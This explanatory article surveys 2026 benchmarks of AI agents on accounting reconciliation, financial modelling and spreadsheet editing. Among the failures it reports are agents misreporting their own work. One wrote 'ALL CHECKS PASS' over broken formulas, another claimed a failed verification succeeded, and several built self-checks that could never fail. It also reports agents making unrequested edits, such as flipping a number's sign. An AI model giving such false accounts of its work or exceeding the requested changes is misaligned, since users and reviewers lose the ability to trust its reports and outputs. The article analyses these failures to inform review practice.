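For each task, the experts wrote a rubric listing the facts a correct answer must contain, with an average of 13.7 items. An LLM judge marks each item as met or not met based only on the agent's final answer. On 1,687 items that three experts had also marked, the judge's marks matched the experts' majority decision 97.1% of the time. In a separate check, new experts solved 20 of the tasks from scratch and disagreed with the official answers on 3 of 276 items.

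A published sample task shows how a reconciliation can pass while missing the error that matters. A law firm sometimes pays costs on behalf of a client and expects to recover them later, so it should record those payments as an asset. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile the firm's list of these advances with its general ledger and look for misclassified costs. It found $0.00 in both and reported that they agreed. It recommended relabelling $2,950 of transactions and concluded that the ledger needed no dollar adjustment.

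The firm had recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense when they belonged in the asset account. Both records omitted the same amount, so they matched. The agent had retrieved the bills but had not opened the document that set out the firm's right to recover the cost, and it treated the zero balance as evidence that nothing was missing. It still met 11 of the 24 rubric items, which have equal weight, so it scored 46%.

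### Passing once and passing every time

Benchek and colleagues ran each of nine models eight times on every task. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, meeting 56.4% of rubric items on average, but a much smaller share of runs met every item.

| Model | Rubric items met | Tasks fully passed in a single run | Passed at least once in eight | Passed all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
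| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |

If an agent has a 50% chance of passing a task and its runs are independent, it has a 99.6% chance (1 − 0.5^8) of passing at least once in eight runs and a 0.4% chance (0.5^8) of passing all eight. A vendor's choice of measure can therefore make the same agent look almost perfect or almost useless.

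Fable 5's chance of passing varied from task to task. If it had been the same for every task, the single-run rate of 9.5% would imply passing about 55% of tasks at least once and practically none every time. Fable 5 actually passed 20.1% at least once and 1.9% every time. It could do a few tasks reliably, never fully passed about 80%, and passed about 18% in some runs but not others. The figures imply an average pass rate of around 40% for that last group.

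A single run can't show which group a task belongs to. An agent that reconciles an account perfectly in a trial may fail on the same account and files the next day. Running it eight times helps only if someone can recognise the correct answer. A majority vote may not identify it, since agents can repeat a mistake. For example, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of one new lease as the total for the whole company.

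A full pass is a demanding standard, because a run fails if it misses one minor item. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest share of tasks passed in all eight runs, at 2.6%, or about four tasks. With so few tasks and a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 5.2%, its lead is very weak evidence that it is more consistent than the other models.

The tasks are also harder than ordinary bookkeeping. The experts wrote 599 tasks, but models scored consistently well on them, so Benchek and colleagues kept only the companies on which three leading models did worst. They also removed 24 tasks where the right response was to refuse or ask for more information. Removing these makes the benchmark easier to run, but agents get no credit for abstaining when the records don't support an answer, which is what the AccountingBench agents needed to do.

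### Why the runs failed

To see what went wrong, the researchers sampled 74 low-scoring runs from the three best models and had a language model label each one.

| Main failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | 53 |
| Finding information | 10 |
| Following instructions | 8 |
| Planning and self-correction | 3 |
| Using tools | 0 |

The largest group of the 74 reasoning failures, 22 runs, involved faulty judgment about something other than a number. Fable 5, for instance, treated a programme director's report as written permission from a donor and released $15,000 of restricted funds. Another 16 runs selected or combined data wrongly. In seven, the agent worked out a correct intermediate result and then dropped or contradicted it. None of the 74 was classified as a faulty calculation.

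That last result fits the very low share of arithmetic errors that Guan and colleagues found in financial-analysis runs. The rest of the breakdown is quite different. They blamed most wrong runs on problems with evidence, while only 14% of failures here came from finding information. Some of the gap must come from how the two studies label failures. If an agent reads the right report but mistakes it for a donor's permission, that counts as a reasoning failure here and could easily count as an evidence failure in their scheme. A language model assigned the labels here too, so the exact shares deserve little weight.

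### More money and a better harness

Two experiments tested whether agents would do better with more resources or better software around them. The first ran five models at budgets of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task. Fable 5 met 11.8% of rubric items at $1 and 55.2% at $50, while Muse Spark 1.1 started at 47.2% and gained only 4.7 points.

Most of that contrast comes from token prices. One dollar paid for about 71,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) with Fable 5 and about 645,000 with Muse Spark. With one dollar, Fable 5 could hardly read the files, and it scored zero on 38.8% of tasks. At the $50 limit, Fable 5 spent $32.36 per run on average and Muse Spark spent $5.25, and their scores were within four points of each other.

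Within any one budget, scores tended to be lower on tasks where an agent used more tokens, or showed no clear relationship to token use. Harder tasks probably use more tokens and still go badly, so these runs alone can make using more tokens look harmful, even though raising the limit improved scores. For three models, however, removing the usual limit of five million tokens gave slightly lower scores than keeping it.

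The second experiment compared a basic harness, which lets the model call tools until it answers, with one designed to resemble Ramp's internal system. The Ramp harness has a retry guard, which blocks a tool call identical to an earlier one. The harness also checks a call's arguments before running it, and returns an error message if the model calls a tool it can't use. The agent can hand off smaller jobs to subagents, which can read files in parallel, but changes to records run one at a time to avoid conflicts.

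This raised the average score across eight models by 1.2 points. Grok 4.5 gained 7.5 points, the only statistically reliable improvement, and without it the average gain was 0.3 points. Fable 5 and Muse Spark both scored slightly lower. These results are roughly consistent with the failure labels, because a retry guard cannot correct a wrong judgment about a donor's permission.

Such safeguards, including those that prevent duplicates after a retry, are valuable even if they add no points to a benchmark. The judge reads only the final answer, so an agent that posted the same bill twice would lose no points unless the duplicate changed a figure in that answer. *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the benchmark doesn't test Ramp's actual product, because it leaves out the product's accounting skills, memory and controls.

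### Newer scores and a human comparison

By November 2026 the best average score had risen to 71.5%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%, differences well within the margin of error. The 15-point rise since July is only a rough measure of progress, because the leaderboard now uses 100 tasks instead of 160 and averages four runs instead of three. The best models still "fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try", according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*.

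People also make many mistakes on this work. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a Mercor study in which 12 junior accountants attempted simplified versions of the tasks without AI. Their scores averaged about 37% and ranged from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

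The comparison covered only four tasks, all well defined and of medium length, and an accountant at work would normally know the company and be able to ask a colleague. Even so, a junior accountant's review would probably add little to Opus 5's answers on tasks like these. The harder month-end tasks still need a reviewer, preferably one who opens the underlying documents as well as checking that the totals agree.

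## Building a financial model: correct formulas with wrong results

A financial model is a workbook that projects a company's future from a set of assumptions, and investors use it to decide what the company is worth. Reviewers can't check most of its numbers against documents, the way they check a ledger against invoices and bank statements, because the numbers describe events that haven't happened yet. Agents can now build a model in about half an hour, while an expert needs at least five hours, and several benchmarks from 2026 show where the results go wrong.

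### How a discounted cash flow model fits together

The most common way to value a company is a discounted cash flow (DCF) model. It forecasts the cash the company will generate each year and converts each amount to its value today, because cash that arrives later is worth less. At a discount rate of 9%, $109 received in one year is worth $100 today.

The yearly forecast has to stop somewhere, often after five or ten years. A single figure, the terminal value, stands for all the cash after that. If the last year's cash flow is C, and cash flow then grows at a constant rate g forever, the terminal value at a discount rate r is:

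C × (1 + g) / (r − g)

The calculation runs through several sheets. An assumptions sheet holds inputs such as sales growth and the tax rate, and the income statement uses them to calculate profit. The balance sheet tracks what the company owns and owes, including unpaid customer bills. The cash flow statement adjusts profit for changes in those balances to get the year's cash. The valuation sheet discounts that cash and subtracts debt to find the value of the shareholders' stake. Some of the calculations are circular because interest depends on debt, debt depends on how much cash is left to repay it, and cash depends on interest.

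The simplest case has no yearly forecast, and the formula applies from the start. Suppose a company generated $100 million this year and the discount rate is 9%. The brief specifies 2.5% growth, but the agent enters 3.0%.

With 2.5%: 102.5 / 0.065 = $1,577 million

With 3.0%: 103 / 0.06 = $1,717 million

The half-point error raises the company's value by 9%. If the company owes $1,000 million, the shareholders' stake rises from $577 million to $717 million, or 24%. The effect grows as the two rates get closer. At a discount rate of 6%, the same error would add 17%.

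Every formula check still passes, because the formula is correct and refers to the right cells. The balance sheet balances, and 3% is an ordinary growth rate. Only someone who compares the growth cell with the brief will find the mistake.

### The Excel Modeling Benchmark

Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) scores formulas and numbers separately. Its 103 tasks come from investment banking and private equity. For each task, a finance expert built a complete reference workbook, which other experts reviewed.

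Agents do each task in two ways. In Template mode, the agent gets the reference workbook with all values and formulas removed and must fill it in. Its score is the share of graded cells whose values match the reference. In Scratch mode, the agent builds the whole workbook itself, and an LLM judge applies three kinds of check. A numerical check might test whether one group of customers accounts for $24,640 of revenue in December 2019. A formula check tests whether a cell combines the right inputs, and a presentation check covers features such as colour coding and source citations. Vals AI recalculates each workbook in Excel before grading.

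AI in Finance Meetup's newsletter, *Issue 03*, reported that the best model in August passed 88% of formula checks, 80% of presentation checks and 63% of numerical checks. Vals AI gives the same figures for Claude Fable 5. Newer models scored very similarly in the results of 20 October.

| Model | Formula checks | Presentation checks | Numerical checks | Template mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 80% | 63% | 77.0% |
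| Claude Fable 5.1 | 89% | 81% | 64% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90% | 82% | 65% | 80.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 87% | 60% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 87% | 79% | 62% | 54.7% |

The strongest models score much higher than DeepSeek's cheap model in Template mode, but barely higher on the numerical checks in Scratch mode. Claude Haiku 5.5 has the highest numerical score, 69%, but that figure is suspect. Its overall Scratch score, 53.5%, is lower than all three of its component scores, so the component scores probably leave out tasks where it produced nothing to grade.

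Vals AI has since changed the judge and released version 1.1 of the benchmark. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* gives overall scores of 77.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, 76.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 76.0% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Because these scores include partial credit, Vals AI warns against treating a high score as a sign that the workbook is ready for a client.

### How one mistake fails many numerical checks

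The growth rate example shows that a model can have "every formula right" and still produce a wrong number, which is how the newsletter describes the problem. But agents also fail about one formula check in nine, so some of the wrong numbers must come from wrong formulas. The published averages don't show how many.

One mistake can make many numbers wrong, so the gap between 89% and 64% also does not mean that agents make a separate mistake in a third of their numbers. Suppose a workbook has 20 cells in a chain, each calculated from the one before, and only one has a wrong formula. The workbook passes 95% of its formula checks. But the wrong cell and every cell after it have wrong values, so if the mistake is equally likely to be in any cell, the workbook passes only 47.5% of its numerical checks on average. If all the formulas are correct but the input at the start is wrong, the workbook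 passes every formula check and fails every numerical check.

The last cell is wrong in all of these cases, and it is usually the one the user wants. A score of 64% on numbers throughout the workbook may therefore overstate the chance that the final valuation is right.

The scores by type of task fit this explanation. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87% on summaries of company data, where a mistake tends to stay in one place. It scored 70% on both DCF models and models of leveraged buyouts, which are acquisitions paid for largely with debt. Vals AI describes each of these two types of model as one long chain of linked calculations.

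*DeepFinance* (Hahn et al., 2026) found the same pattern in 21 longer tasks, which take a professional 27 hours on average. The best of 22 configurations met 57.6% of the grading criteria. Models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs. They also found evidence that mattered to the decision but did not act on it.

### MBABench-2.0: where the wrong numbers come from

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) examines why the numbers are wrong. Its benchmark, MBABench-2.0, has 101 tasks, the longest of which would take an experienced modeler about 33 hours. The agent receives instructions, assumptions, a list of questions and a set of house standards like those a firm gives its staff. It has to build a workbook that answers the questions.

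One of the 129 criteria is that every answer must be correct, which ordinary code tests. Most of the others concern whether a colleague could read, check and reuse the workbook. An LLM judge grades 109 of the criteria.

With so many criteria, even a very accurate judge raises false alarms. On workbooks that experts had also graded, the judge wrongly flagged 1.8% of the criteria that were met. If all 109 criteria applied and the judge's mistakes were independent, only about 14% of perfect workbooks would have no false alarms (0.982^109). The pass rule therefore allows up to eight violations, with separate limits for four levels of importance. Poeltl and colleagues calculate that a perfect workbook would pass about 95% of the time under this rule. The judge also missed 11% of real violations, so some workbooks probably passed when they should have failed.

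Even so, the best of 20 agents, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex, passed only 16% of tasks. On numerical accuracy alone, the top agent got 59% of tasks of medium or greater difficulty right, and 45% of those in the hardest group. This accuracy measure is strict because one wrong answer fails the task, and some tasks have more than a hundred questions. If errors were independent, an agent with 99% accuracy per question would have only a 27% chance of getting every question right in a 130-question task.

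Poeltl and colleagues went through every attempt with a wrong answer and assigned it a cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paid the full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgment | 28% | Repaid debt only from cash and left an agreed credit line unused |
| Failed delivery | 15% | Left every answer cell blank |
| Faulty implementation | 11% | Modelled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
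| No sense check | 2% | Let a product's share of customers grow past 100% |

Most checks would miss the payroll error, in which the agent treated a month's pay as half a month's. The salary matches the brief, the formula refers to the right cell, and the cost flows correctly through all three financial statements. A value check would pass, but a binding check on the period would fail. In another case, an agent compared gross profit including other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it, although both figures were in the source.

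Misreading and poor judgment accounted for 85% of wrong attempts by the Claude and GPT agents, and errors in building or delivering the workbook for 13%. For the other agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents made far fewer building errors, but not fewer errors of reading or judgment. So formula checks are best at finding the errors that better models have largely stopped making.

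### A valuation with 3,653 days

In the DayMonthYear task, for example, an agent can easily get a plausible but wrong result. It has to forecast a company's three financial statements for every day of ten years, value the company, and answer 130 questions.

A cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February. An agent that divides the yearly total by 12 gets $3,041.67 for every month. The annual total is still $36,500, so checking it would not reveal the error.

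The model can also use the wrong valuation date. The user wants the company's value on 20 July 2027, but Excel's NPV function gives its value at the end of 2026, 201 days too early. At a discount rate of 9%, the July value would be about 4.9% higher. A difference of that size is easy to miss in a company's valuation but large enough to matter in a negotiation over price.

The discount rate also involves a loop. It is a weighted average of the returns shareholders and lenders expect, and the weights depend on the value of the shareholders' stake, which the model uses the discount rate to calculate. The usual solution is to guess the stake's value, calculate a new one from it, and repeat with each result until the two values agree. If an agent guessed $60 million, got $80 million and stopped, the formulas would be correct, but the discount rate would still assume a stake of $60 million.

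Only one agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork app, answered all 130 questions correctly. Kimi K3 replaced the daily model with 120 monthly periods, which avoided the difficulty.

### What the harness changes

Poeltl and colleagues ran the same models in up to four kinds of harness: the vendors' own apps, coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code, Excel add-ins, and a simple harness of their own. The same model's pass rate varied a great deal between harnesses, but numerical accuracy was largely stable across the commercial ones.

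This makes sense because a harness can supply formatting instructions, recalculate the workbook and let the agent see how a sheet looks, but none of that helps much if the AI model gets the employees' pay frequency wrong. A similar reason probably explains why the Ramp-style harness in APEX-Accounting made little difference to most models' scores.

*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), the earlier version of the benchmark, appears to give the harness more credit, concluding that it was a main driver of performance, more so than the underlying model. But its score combined accuracy with the quality of formulas and formatting, so the two findings are compatible. Neither team had access to the design of the commercial harnesses, so they could not say which features helped.

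A better harness mostly makes the workbook easier to review, which is useful. Poeltl and colleagues cite Barclays' purchase of Lehman Brothers assets in 2008, when an unclear spreadsheet led the bank to buy 179 more assets than it intended. But good presentation isn't evidence that the numbers are right, and it can make a wrong valuation more convincing. Specialised products don't always present their work better, either. The Excel add-ins produced workbooks that were harder to audit than those from the same models in the vendors' own apps, often with no sources for assumptions and no notes on formulas.

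### Why hardcoded values defeat review

Yen and colleagues found that several agents, including the Excel add-ins and ChatGPT Pro, tended to deliver hardcoded values, which are typed-in numbers where formulas should be. The numbers were typically correct. The agents seem to have calculated them elsewhere, for example in a program, and then pasted them in.

In one task, a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows, Claude's web app filled the output columns this way. The workbook would have passed a comparison with the reference values, but the LLM judge failed it because the missing logic made it "unauditable".

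In the terminal value example, if the valuation cell contains a formula, a reviewer can follow it to the growth rate, see 3.0% and ask where it came from. If the cell contains only the number 1,717, the reviewer has to rebuild the calculation to check it, and the agent has saved very little work.

A correct hardcoded number also becomes wrong when an assumption changes. If the reviewer corrects growth from 3.0% to 2.5%, a typed-in 1,717 doesn't change. A partly hardcoded formula is harder to spot. Suppose the agent wrote 103 / (9% − g), with next year's cash flow typed in. The formula gives the right value at 3.0% growth, but at 2.5% it gives 1,585 instead of 1,577. Because the value falls, as it should, the reviewer has little reason to suspect an error.

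Cowork got all 130 answers right on DayMonthYear but failed the task. It had hardcoded the dates and the ten-year horizon, so its financial model broke when key inputs changed substantially. Of the 14 agents in commercial harnesses or coding tools, 11 hardcoded the timeline in a similar way.

Valuation models exist largely so that people can change the assumptions, and a pasted value doesn't update when they do. But pasted values can't fail the way some agents' formulas did, by turning into error messages once Excel recalculated the workbook. If the user needs only one figure and will never change an assumption, pasting the value may be safer, although the user still has to trust a number with no visible derivation.

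### What a reference workbook can reveal

Comparing values with a reference workbook finds any mistake that changes a graded number, whatever its cause. It would catch the 3.0% growth rate, the double payroll and the missing loan payment.

Checking only the final number doesn't catch mistakes that leave it unchanged. In MBABench, Claude's web app was asked to add up a company's earnings over the latest four quarters, but its formula shifted the range by one quarter. The quarterly figures were so close together that the answer still came out as expected. The LLM judge found the error by examining the formula. The error would have mattered if someone had entered figures for a company with seasonal sales.

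A real user has no reference workbook, because someone who had the correct model would not need an agent to build it. Real requests are also more ambiguous than benchmark tasks. Poeltl and colleagues repeatedly revised their instructions to remove ambiguity, and the experts fixed the assumptions in advance. Without fixed assumptions, two competent analysts might choose long-term growth rates of 2.5% and 3.0% for the same company, and each could defend the choice. Comparing an agent's workbook with a reference can show where the agent departed from an instruction, but not how fast the company will grow over the next 50 years.

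The checks that agents build into their own workbooks are a poor replacement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years. An average always lies in that range, so the check could never fail. Grok 4.6 built a summary cell that displayed "OK" unless one of the checks above it displayed "FAIL", so it would display "OK" even if a check broke and displayed an error message. Dozens of workbooks from several agents had this flaw.

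Comparing financial models from several agents would reveal a loan payment that only one of them left out, but not a mistake they share. One question in DayMonthYear asked for the cash flow from changes in share capital. The correct answer was $26.4 million, but seven agents gave the share capital balance, $933.6 million. A user who took their agreement as confirmation would have accepted a figure about 35 times too large.

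## Editing and debugging an existing workbook: SpreadsheetBench 2 and GDP.xlsx

Finance staff do much of their spreadsheet work in existing workbooks. They update an assumption, add a debt schedule or try to find out why a total looks wrong. Two benchmarks from 2026 test agents on parts of this work. In SpreadsheetBench 2, agents complete and repair workbooks, and in GDP.xlsx, they answer questions about files they have never seen.

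### Why an edit is harder to check than a new sheet

A reviewer knows to check all of a new workbook because the agent made everything in it. In an edited workbook, the agent's changes sit among thousands of cells that it should have left alone. Changing one rent on a lease sheet can alter the income on a forecast sheet and the interest cover on a loan sheet. The agent may also have changed a cell unrelated to the request, on a sheet the reviewer has no reason to open.

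Adding or deleting rows is especially risky because formulas refer to other cells by position. If someone deletes a row that a formula uses, Excel replaces the reference with #REF!, and the error spreads to every cell that depends on it. If someone adds a row just below the range of a sum, the total leaves it out and no error appears. *Kale* (Coblenz, Yim and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that such structural changes are a common and serious risk for spreadsheet users. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) reports that models often confuse emptying cells with deleting their rows, and that shifting rows can invalidate edits a model makes with its own Python code.

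*BLUEFIN* (Kundurthy, Na et al., 2026) tested five models on both editing and building financial workbooks, and all five scored lower on editing. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 49.4% on edits and 66.7% on new workbooks. The comparison is rough because only nine tasks involved new workbooks, and their scoring gave more weight to presentation.

Agents also do worse when a job combines several tasks. *FINCH* (2025) tested agents on workflows drawn largely from Enron's spreadsheets and emails. Human graders failed any result with a critical error, an omission or an unintended change. GPT 5.1 Pro passed 44.3% of workflows with one or two tasks and 23.5% of those with more.

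### SpreadsheetBench 2: repairing a workbook without damaging it

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models on 321 tasks of three types. In the 197 generation tasks, the agent fills in missing parts of a financial model or a simpler template. In the 100 debugging tasks, it finds and repairs errors, and in the 24 visualization tasks, it makes charts. The average task has 11.8 sheets and requires changes to 593.5 cells.

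The figure of 593 includes every cell whose value or formula differs between the starting workbook and the finished one. The number of separate edits can be much smaller, because repairing a single formula can change hundreds of cells. In one published example, #REF! errors fill nearly every forecast cell in a table of investment returns.

To make the debugging tasks, finance professionals built correct workbooks from company filings and other public data, then planted errors in them. There are ten kinds of error:

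- Calculation: double counting, averages over the wrong range, wrong signs and mixed units.
- References: broken links between sheets, faulty lookups, references that shift wrongly when copied, and formulas that return error messages.
- Construction: constants typed into formulas, and inconsistent colour coding.

The instructions don't give the errors' locations. One begins "Please audit and fix this file thoroughly". The workbooks average 21 sheets, and the largest has 99. Two other experts tried to solve each task without seeing the answer, and the team revised or dropped tasks that proved ambiguous.

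Ordinary code grades the result by calculating the share of target cells with the right value. It marks the task as passed only if every cell in the workbook matches the experts' version, including the cells that should not have changed.

| Model | All tasks passed | Debugging tasks passed | Target cells correct in debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% | 12% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.8% | 8% | 39.1% |
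| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.7% | 7% | 41.9% |
| GLM-5 | 17.1% | 7% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.6% | 10% | 28.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 14.6% | 4% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 11.2% | 3% | 24.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 7.2% | 4% | 16.8% |

The debugging ranking means little because, with 100 tasks, a pass rate of 12% has a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 20%, which includes the scores of four other models. The grading is also strict enough to fail some defensible work. In a Procter & Gamble model, Opus 4.6 included short-term borrowings in the debt-to-equity ratio and got 0.459 instead of 0.227. Zhu and colleagues count this as an error because the ratio conventionally uses only long-term borrowings, but many analysts would include both.

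Newer models have not clearly done better. In July 2026 the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot published overall scores of 34.8% for Kimi K3, 34.7% for Claude Fable 5 and 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These runs used different harnesses, which can affect scores. When Zhu and colleagues ran GLM-5 in four harnesses on 50 tasks, its pass rate ranged from 8.7% to 15.5%. Zhang (2026) reports in *从表格到教育医疗，国产垂类AI正跑赢国际大厂？* that by September a specialised agent from the Chinese office suite WPS led the leaderboard with 50.86%. Neither Moonshot nor Zhang gives a separate debugging score.

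### Why repairs fail

The most visible errors, those that show a message such as #REF!, were the hardest to repair. Opus 4.6 got only 18.4% of target cells right in tasks with these errors, compared with 86.6% in tasks with wrong signs. The message marks where the formula broke, but the original reference is gone, so the agent has to work out from the rest of the workbook what the formula pointed to.

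Zhu and colleagues used an AI tool to sort Opus 4.6's failures into six categories. In the two largest, Opus inspected the workbook too little before editing it or changed the wrong cells. Opus spent more than 60% of its debugging steps on inspection, so haste alone can't explain why it inspected too little.

The first category also includes at least one case where inspection worked. In a model of the car-repair chain Monro, Opus found three instances of double counting but fixed only two. It grouped the third with some genuinely ambiguous formulas, although two lines of the balance sheet were taking their values from the same cells. One figure further down came out as 1,259.34 instead of 1,094.14, about 15% too high.

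In a spreadsheet model of the software company Atlassian, Opus had to correct font colours, which show whether a cell contains an input or a formula. It made none of the required colour changes and 13 other changes, mostly to formulas. In one cell, it changed −0.3 to 0.3 when it should only have turned the text blue. A reviewer checking the colours would have seen that the task wasn't done, but might have missed the changed number.

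Filling in an empty cell can also break formulas elsewhere in the workbook. In a banking model, Opus wrote textbook formulas that pointed to the wrong rows, and only 3 of 73 target cells were right. Some of the cells it filled had been blank, and formulas that relied on those blanks counting as zero broke as well.

An agent can clear an error message without repairing the workbook. MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one of its own errors in 34% of the debugging tasks where it made any, but passed only 3% of those tasks.

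### GDP.xlsx: the rows that are missing

Before an agent can update every lease that is due for a rent review, it has to find them all. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests this kind of search with 70 requests about workbooks and data files from 13 fields of work. An LLM judge that can open the workbook grades only the agent's written answer, not any file the agent edits. The judge applies about 11 criteria per request, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. For 39 of the requests, the answer must include every item in a set and nothing else.

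Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate, 38.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 30.3%. The median across 20 model configurations was 19.3%. These rates probably understate how well agents handle ordinary requests, because the experts based each task on work where AI models had already failed them.

One request asked for a table of property tenancies with "discounts ending or actionable breaks". A break clause lets a tenant leave before the lease ends. Nine tenancies qualified, and Muse Spark 1.3 listed six of them and no others. The three it missed qualified only because of break clauses, which were on a separate sheet, BreakClauses, where a filter hid one of the three.

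A reviewer could compare each of the six rows with the workbook and find nothing wrong. Value checks and binding checks both start from a number in the answer, so neither could detect the missing tenancies. The answer had perfect precision (the share of returned items that are correct), but its recall (the share of correct items that were returned) was only 67%, and recall can't be measured by checking only the returned rows.

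A reviewer has to start from the source to find omissions. Suppose the workbook had 60 tenancies. Checking all six returned rows would not reveal the problem. Testing ten of the other 54 at random would have a 47% chance of finding at least one of the three missing tenancies, provided the reviewer looked at the sheet with the break clauses. A reviewer who used only the sheet the agent used would repeat its mistake.

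GPT-6 Astra made a different kind of omission. When asked which products were ready, it recommended two that looked equally ready on the main status sheet, and it said the workbook did not identify who handled a pending certification. Another sheet identified who handled it and showed that only one of the two products was cleared. An agent's claim that information is missing from a workbook also needs to be checked, by searching the whole file.

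Garre and colleagues point out that a few lines of Python can list every sheet, comment, filter and embedded image in a workbook. Such a list would make the search more thorough, but the agent would still have to recognise which entries meet the request.

### Eight checks on a small workbook

Suppose a property company's workbook has three sheets. The first lists five tenants, with their current rent, the year of their next rent review and their rent for next year. The second subtracts running costs from total rent to get income. Running costs are stored as a negative number. The third divides income by loan interest of $100,000 to get interest cover, which the bank watches.

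The user asks an agent to apply a 10% increase, held in an input cell, to every tenant with a review in 2027. The agent writes a correct formula for tenant A, types in the right number for tenant C and overlooks tenant E, whose row is hidden. It also decides that the negative running costs are a mistake and changes their sign.

| | Before | Correct edit | Agent's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant A (review 2027) | $100,000 | $110,000 | $110,000 |
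| Tenant B (review 2028) | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Tenant C (review 2027) | $60,000 | $66,000 | $66,000, typed in |
| Tenant D (review 2029) | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Tenant E (review 2027, hidden) | $20,000 | $22,000 | $20,000 |
| Total rent | $300,000 | $318,000 | $316,000 |
| Running costs | −$120,000 | −$120,000 | $120,000 |
| Income | $180,000 | $198,000 | $436,000 |
| Interest cover | 1.80 | 1.98 | 4.36 |

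A reviewer who opens only the lease sheet sees two correct increases. A fuller review has eight steps, and each misses something.

1. Keep an untouched copy of the original. The later comparisons depend on it. They won't reveal an error that was already there, such as a review year of 2028 for tenant B when the signed lease gives 2027.
2. Recalculate the whole workbook. A spreadsheet file stores each formula separately from its last result, so if the agent edited the file with a program, interest cover might still read 1.80. Recalculating changes it to 4.36. It reveals nothing about tenant E, whose old formula still works.
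3. Compare every cell with the original, including the formulas as well as the values. This shows the typed-in number for tenant C and the changed sign on running costs. Tenant E's rent doesn't appear among the differences because the agent never changed it.
4. Trace the dependents of each changed cell, which means following the formulas that use it. Total rent rose by $16,000, so income should have risen by the same amount, but it rose by $256,000. If someone had once typed the old total of $300,000 into a board report, tracing would miss it, because no formula connects the two.
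5. Confirm that everything outside the request is unchanged. The request covers next year's rents and whatever depends on them, so running costs should be the same as before. An increase given to tenant B by mistake would pass, since that cell is within the permitted range.
6. Test balances and control totals. Tenants with 2027 reviews pay $180,000 between them, so the new total should be $300,000 plus 10% of $180,000, or $318,000. The agent's total is $2,000 short. If the agent had given tenant E's $2,000 to tenant D, the total would be right.
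7. Change an input and see whether the outputs respond. With a 20% increase, total rent should be $336,000, but the agent's workbook gives $326,000, because the rents of tenants C and E don't move. If the leases actually allowed an increase of only 8%, this test would not reveal it.
8. Count the items that the edit should cover. The sheet lists three reviews in 2027, and the agent changed two rents. The count would miss a sixth tenant whose lease nobody had entered in the workbook.

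Code can do the second, third and fifth steps almost entirely on its own once someone has specified which cells may change. It should match rows by tenant name instead of position, or a single inserted row will make every row below it look changed. The last three steps take more thought because someone has to work out the expected answer without relying on the agent's edit.

Skipping recalculation can undermine the other steps. *SkillFlow* (2026) describes workbooks whose formulas have no stored results, so a checker that reads only stored values has nothing to test.

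The fifth step also needs to cover hidden columns and other open files. *OSGuard* (2026) includes tasks where the agent must update one column without changing the others, one of which is hidden. In other tasks, a decoy workbook is open in front of the correct one.

The agent's own report that it has done these checks is weak evidence. In *MBABench-2.0*, Claude Opus 5 in Claude for Excel wrote "ALL CHECKS PASS" in its summary while the debt calculations contained #NAME? errors. In one SpreadsheetBench 2 task, Opus 4.6 failed three times to verify a chart, then stated that the file confirmed all the data was present.

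*SheetCompass* (2026) gives a checking agent statistics from before and after the edit and a summary of the differences. The checking agent then returns a verdict such as pass, fail or suspicious. This is better than relying on the editing agent's description, but the summary doesn't show changes that the editing agent failed to make, so the checking agent has to infer those from the instruction.

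### What happens when an input changes

BlueFin measures the seventh step directly. For each of 75 editing tasks, an LLM judge opens the agent's workbook, changes an input, recalculates and compares the result with an expected value. In one task, the judge raises a benchmark interest rate from 2.5% to 3.5% and checks whether cash interest for fiscal 2023 becomes $2,065 million. Other criteria cover the formulas and the workbook's values before the judge changes any input.

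| Model | Formula checks passed | Value checks passed | Change-an-input tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.7% | 43.3% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.2% | 42.9% | 33.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.5% | 48.1% | 32.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 43.2% | 24.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 48.6% | 20.3% | 14.8% |

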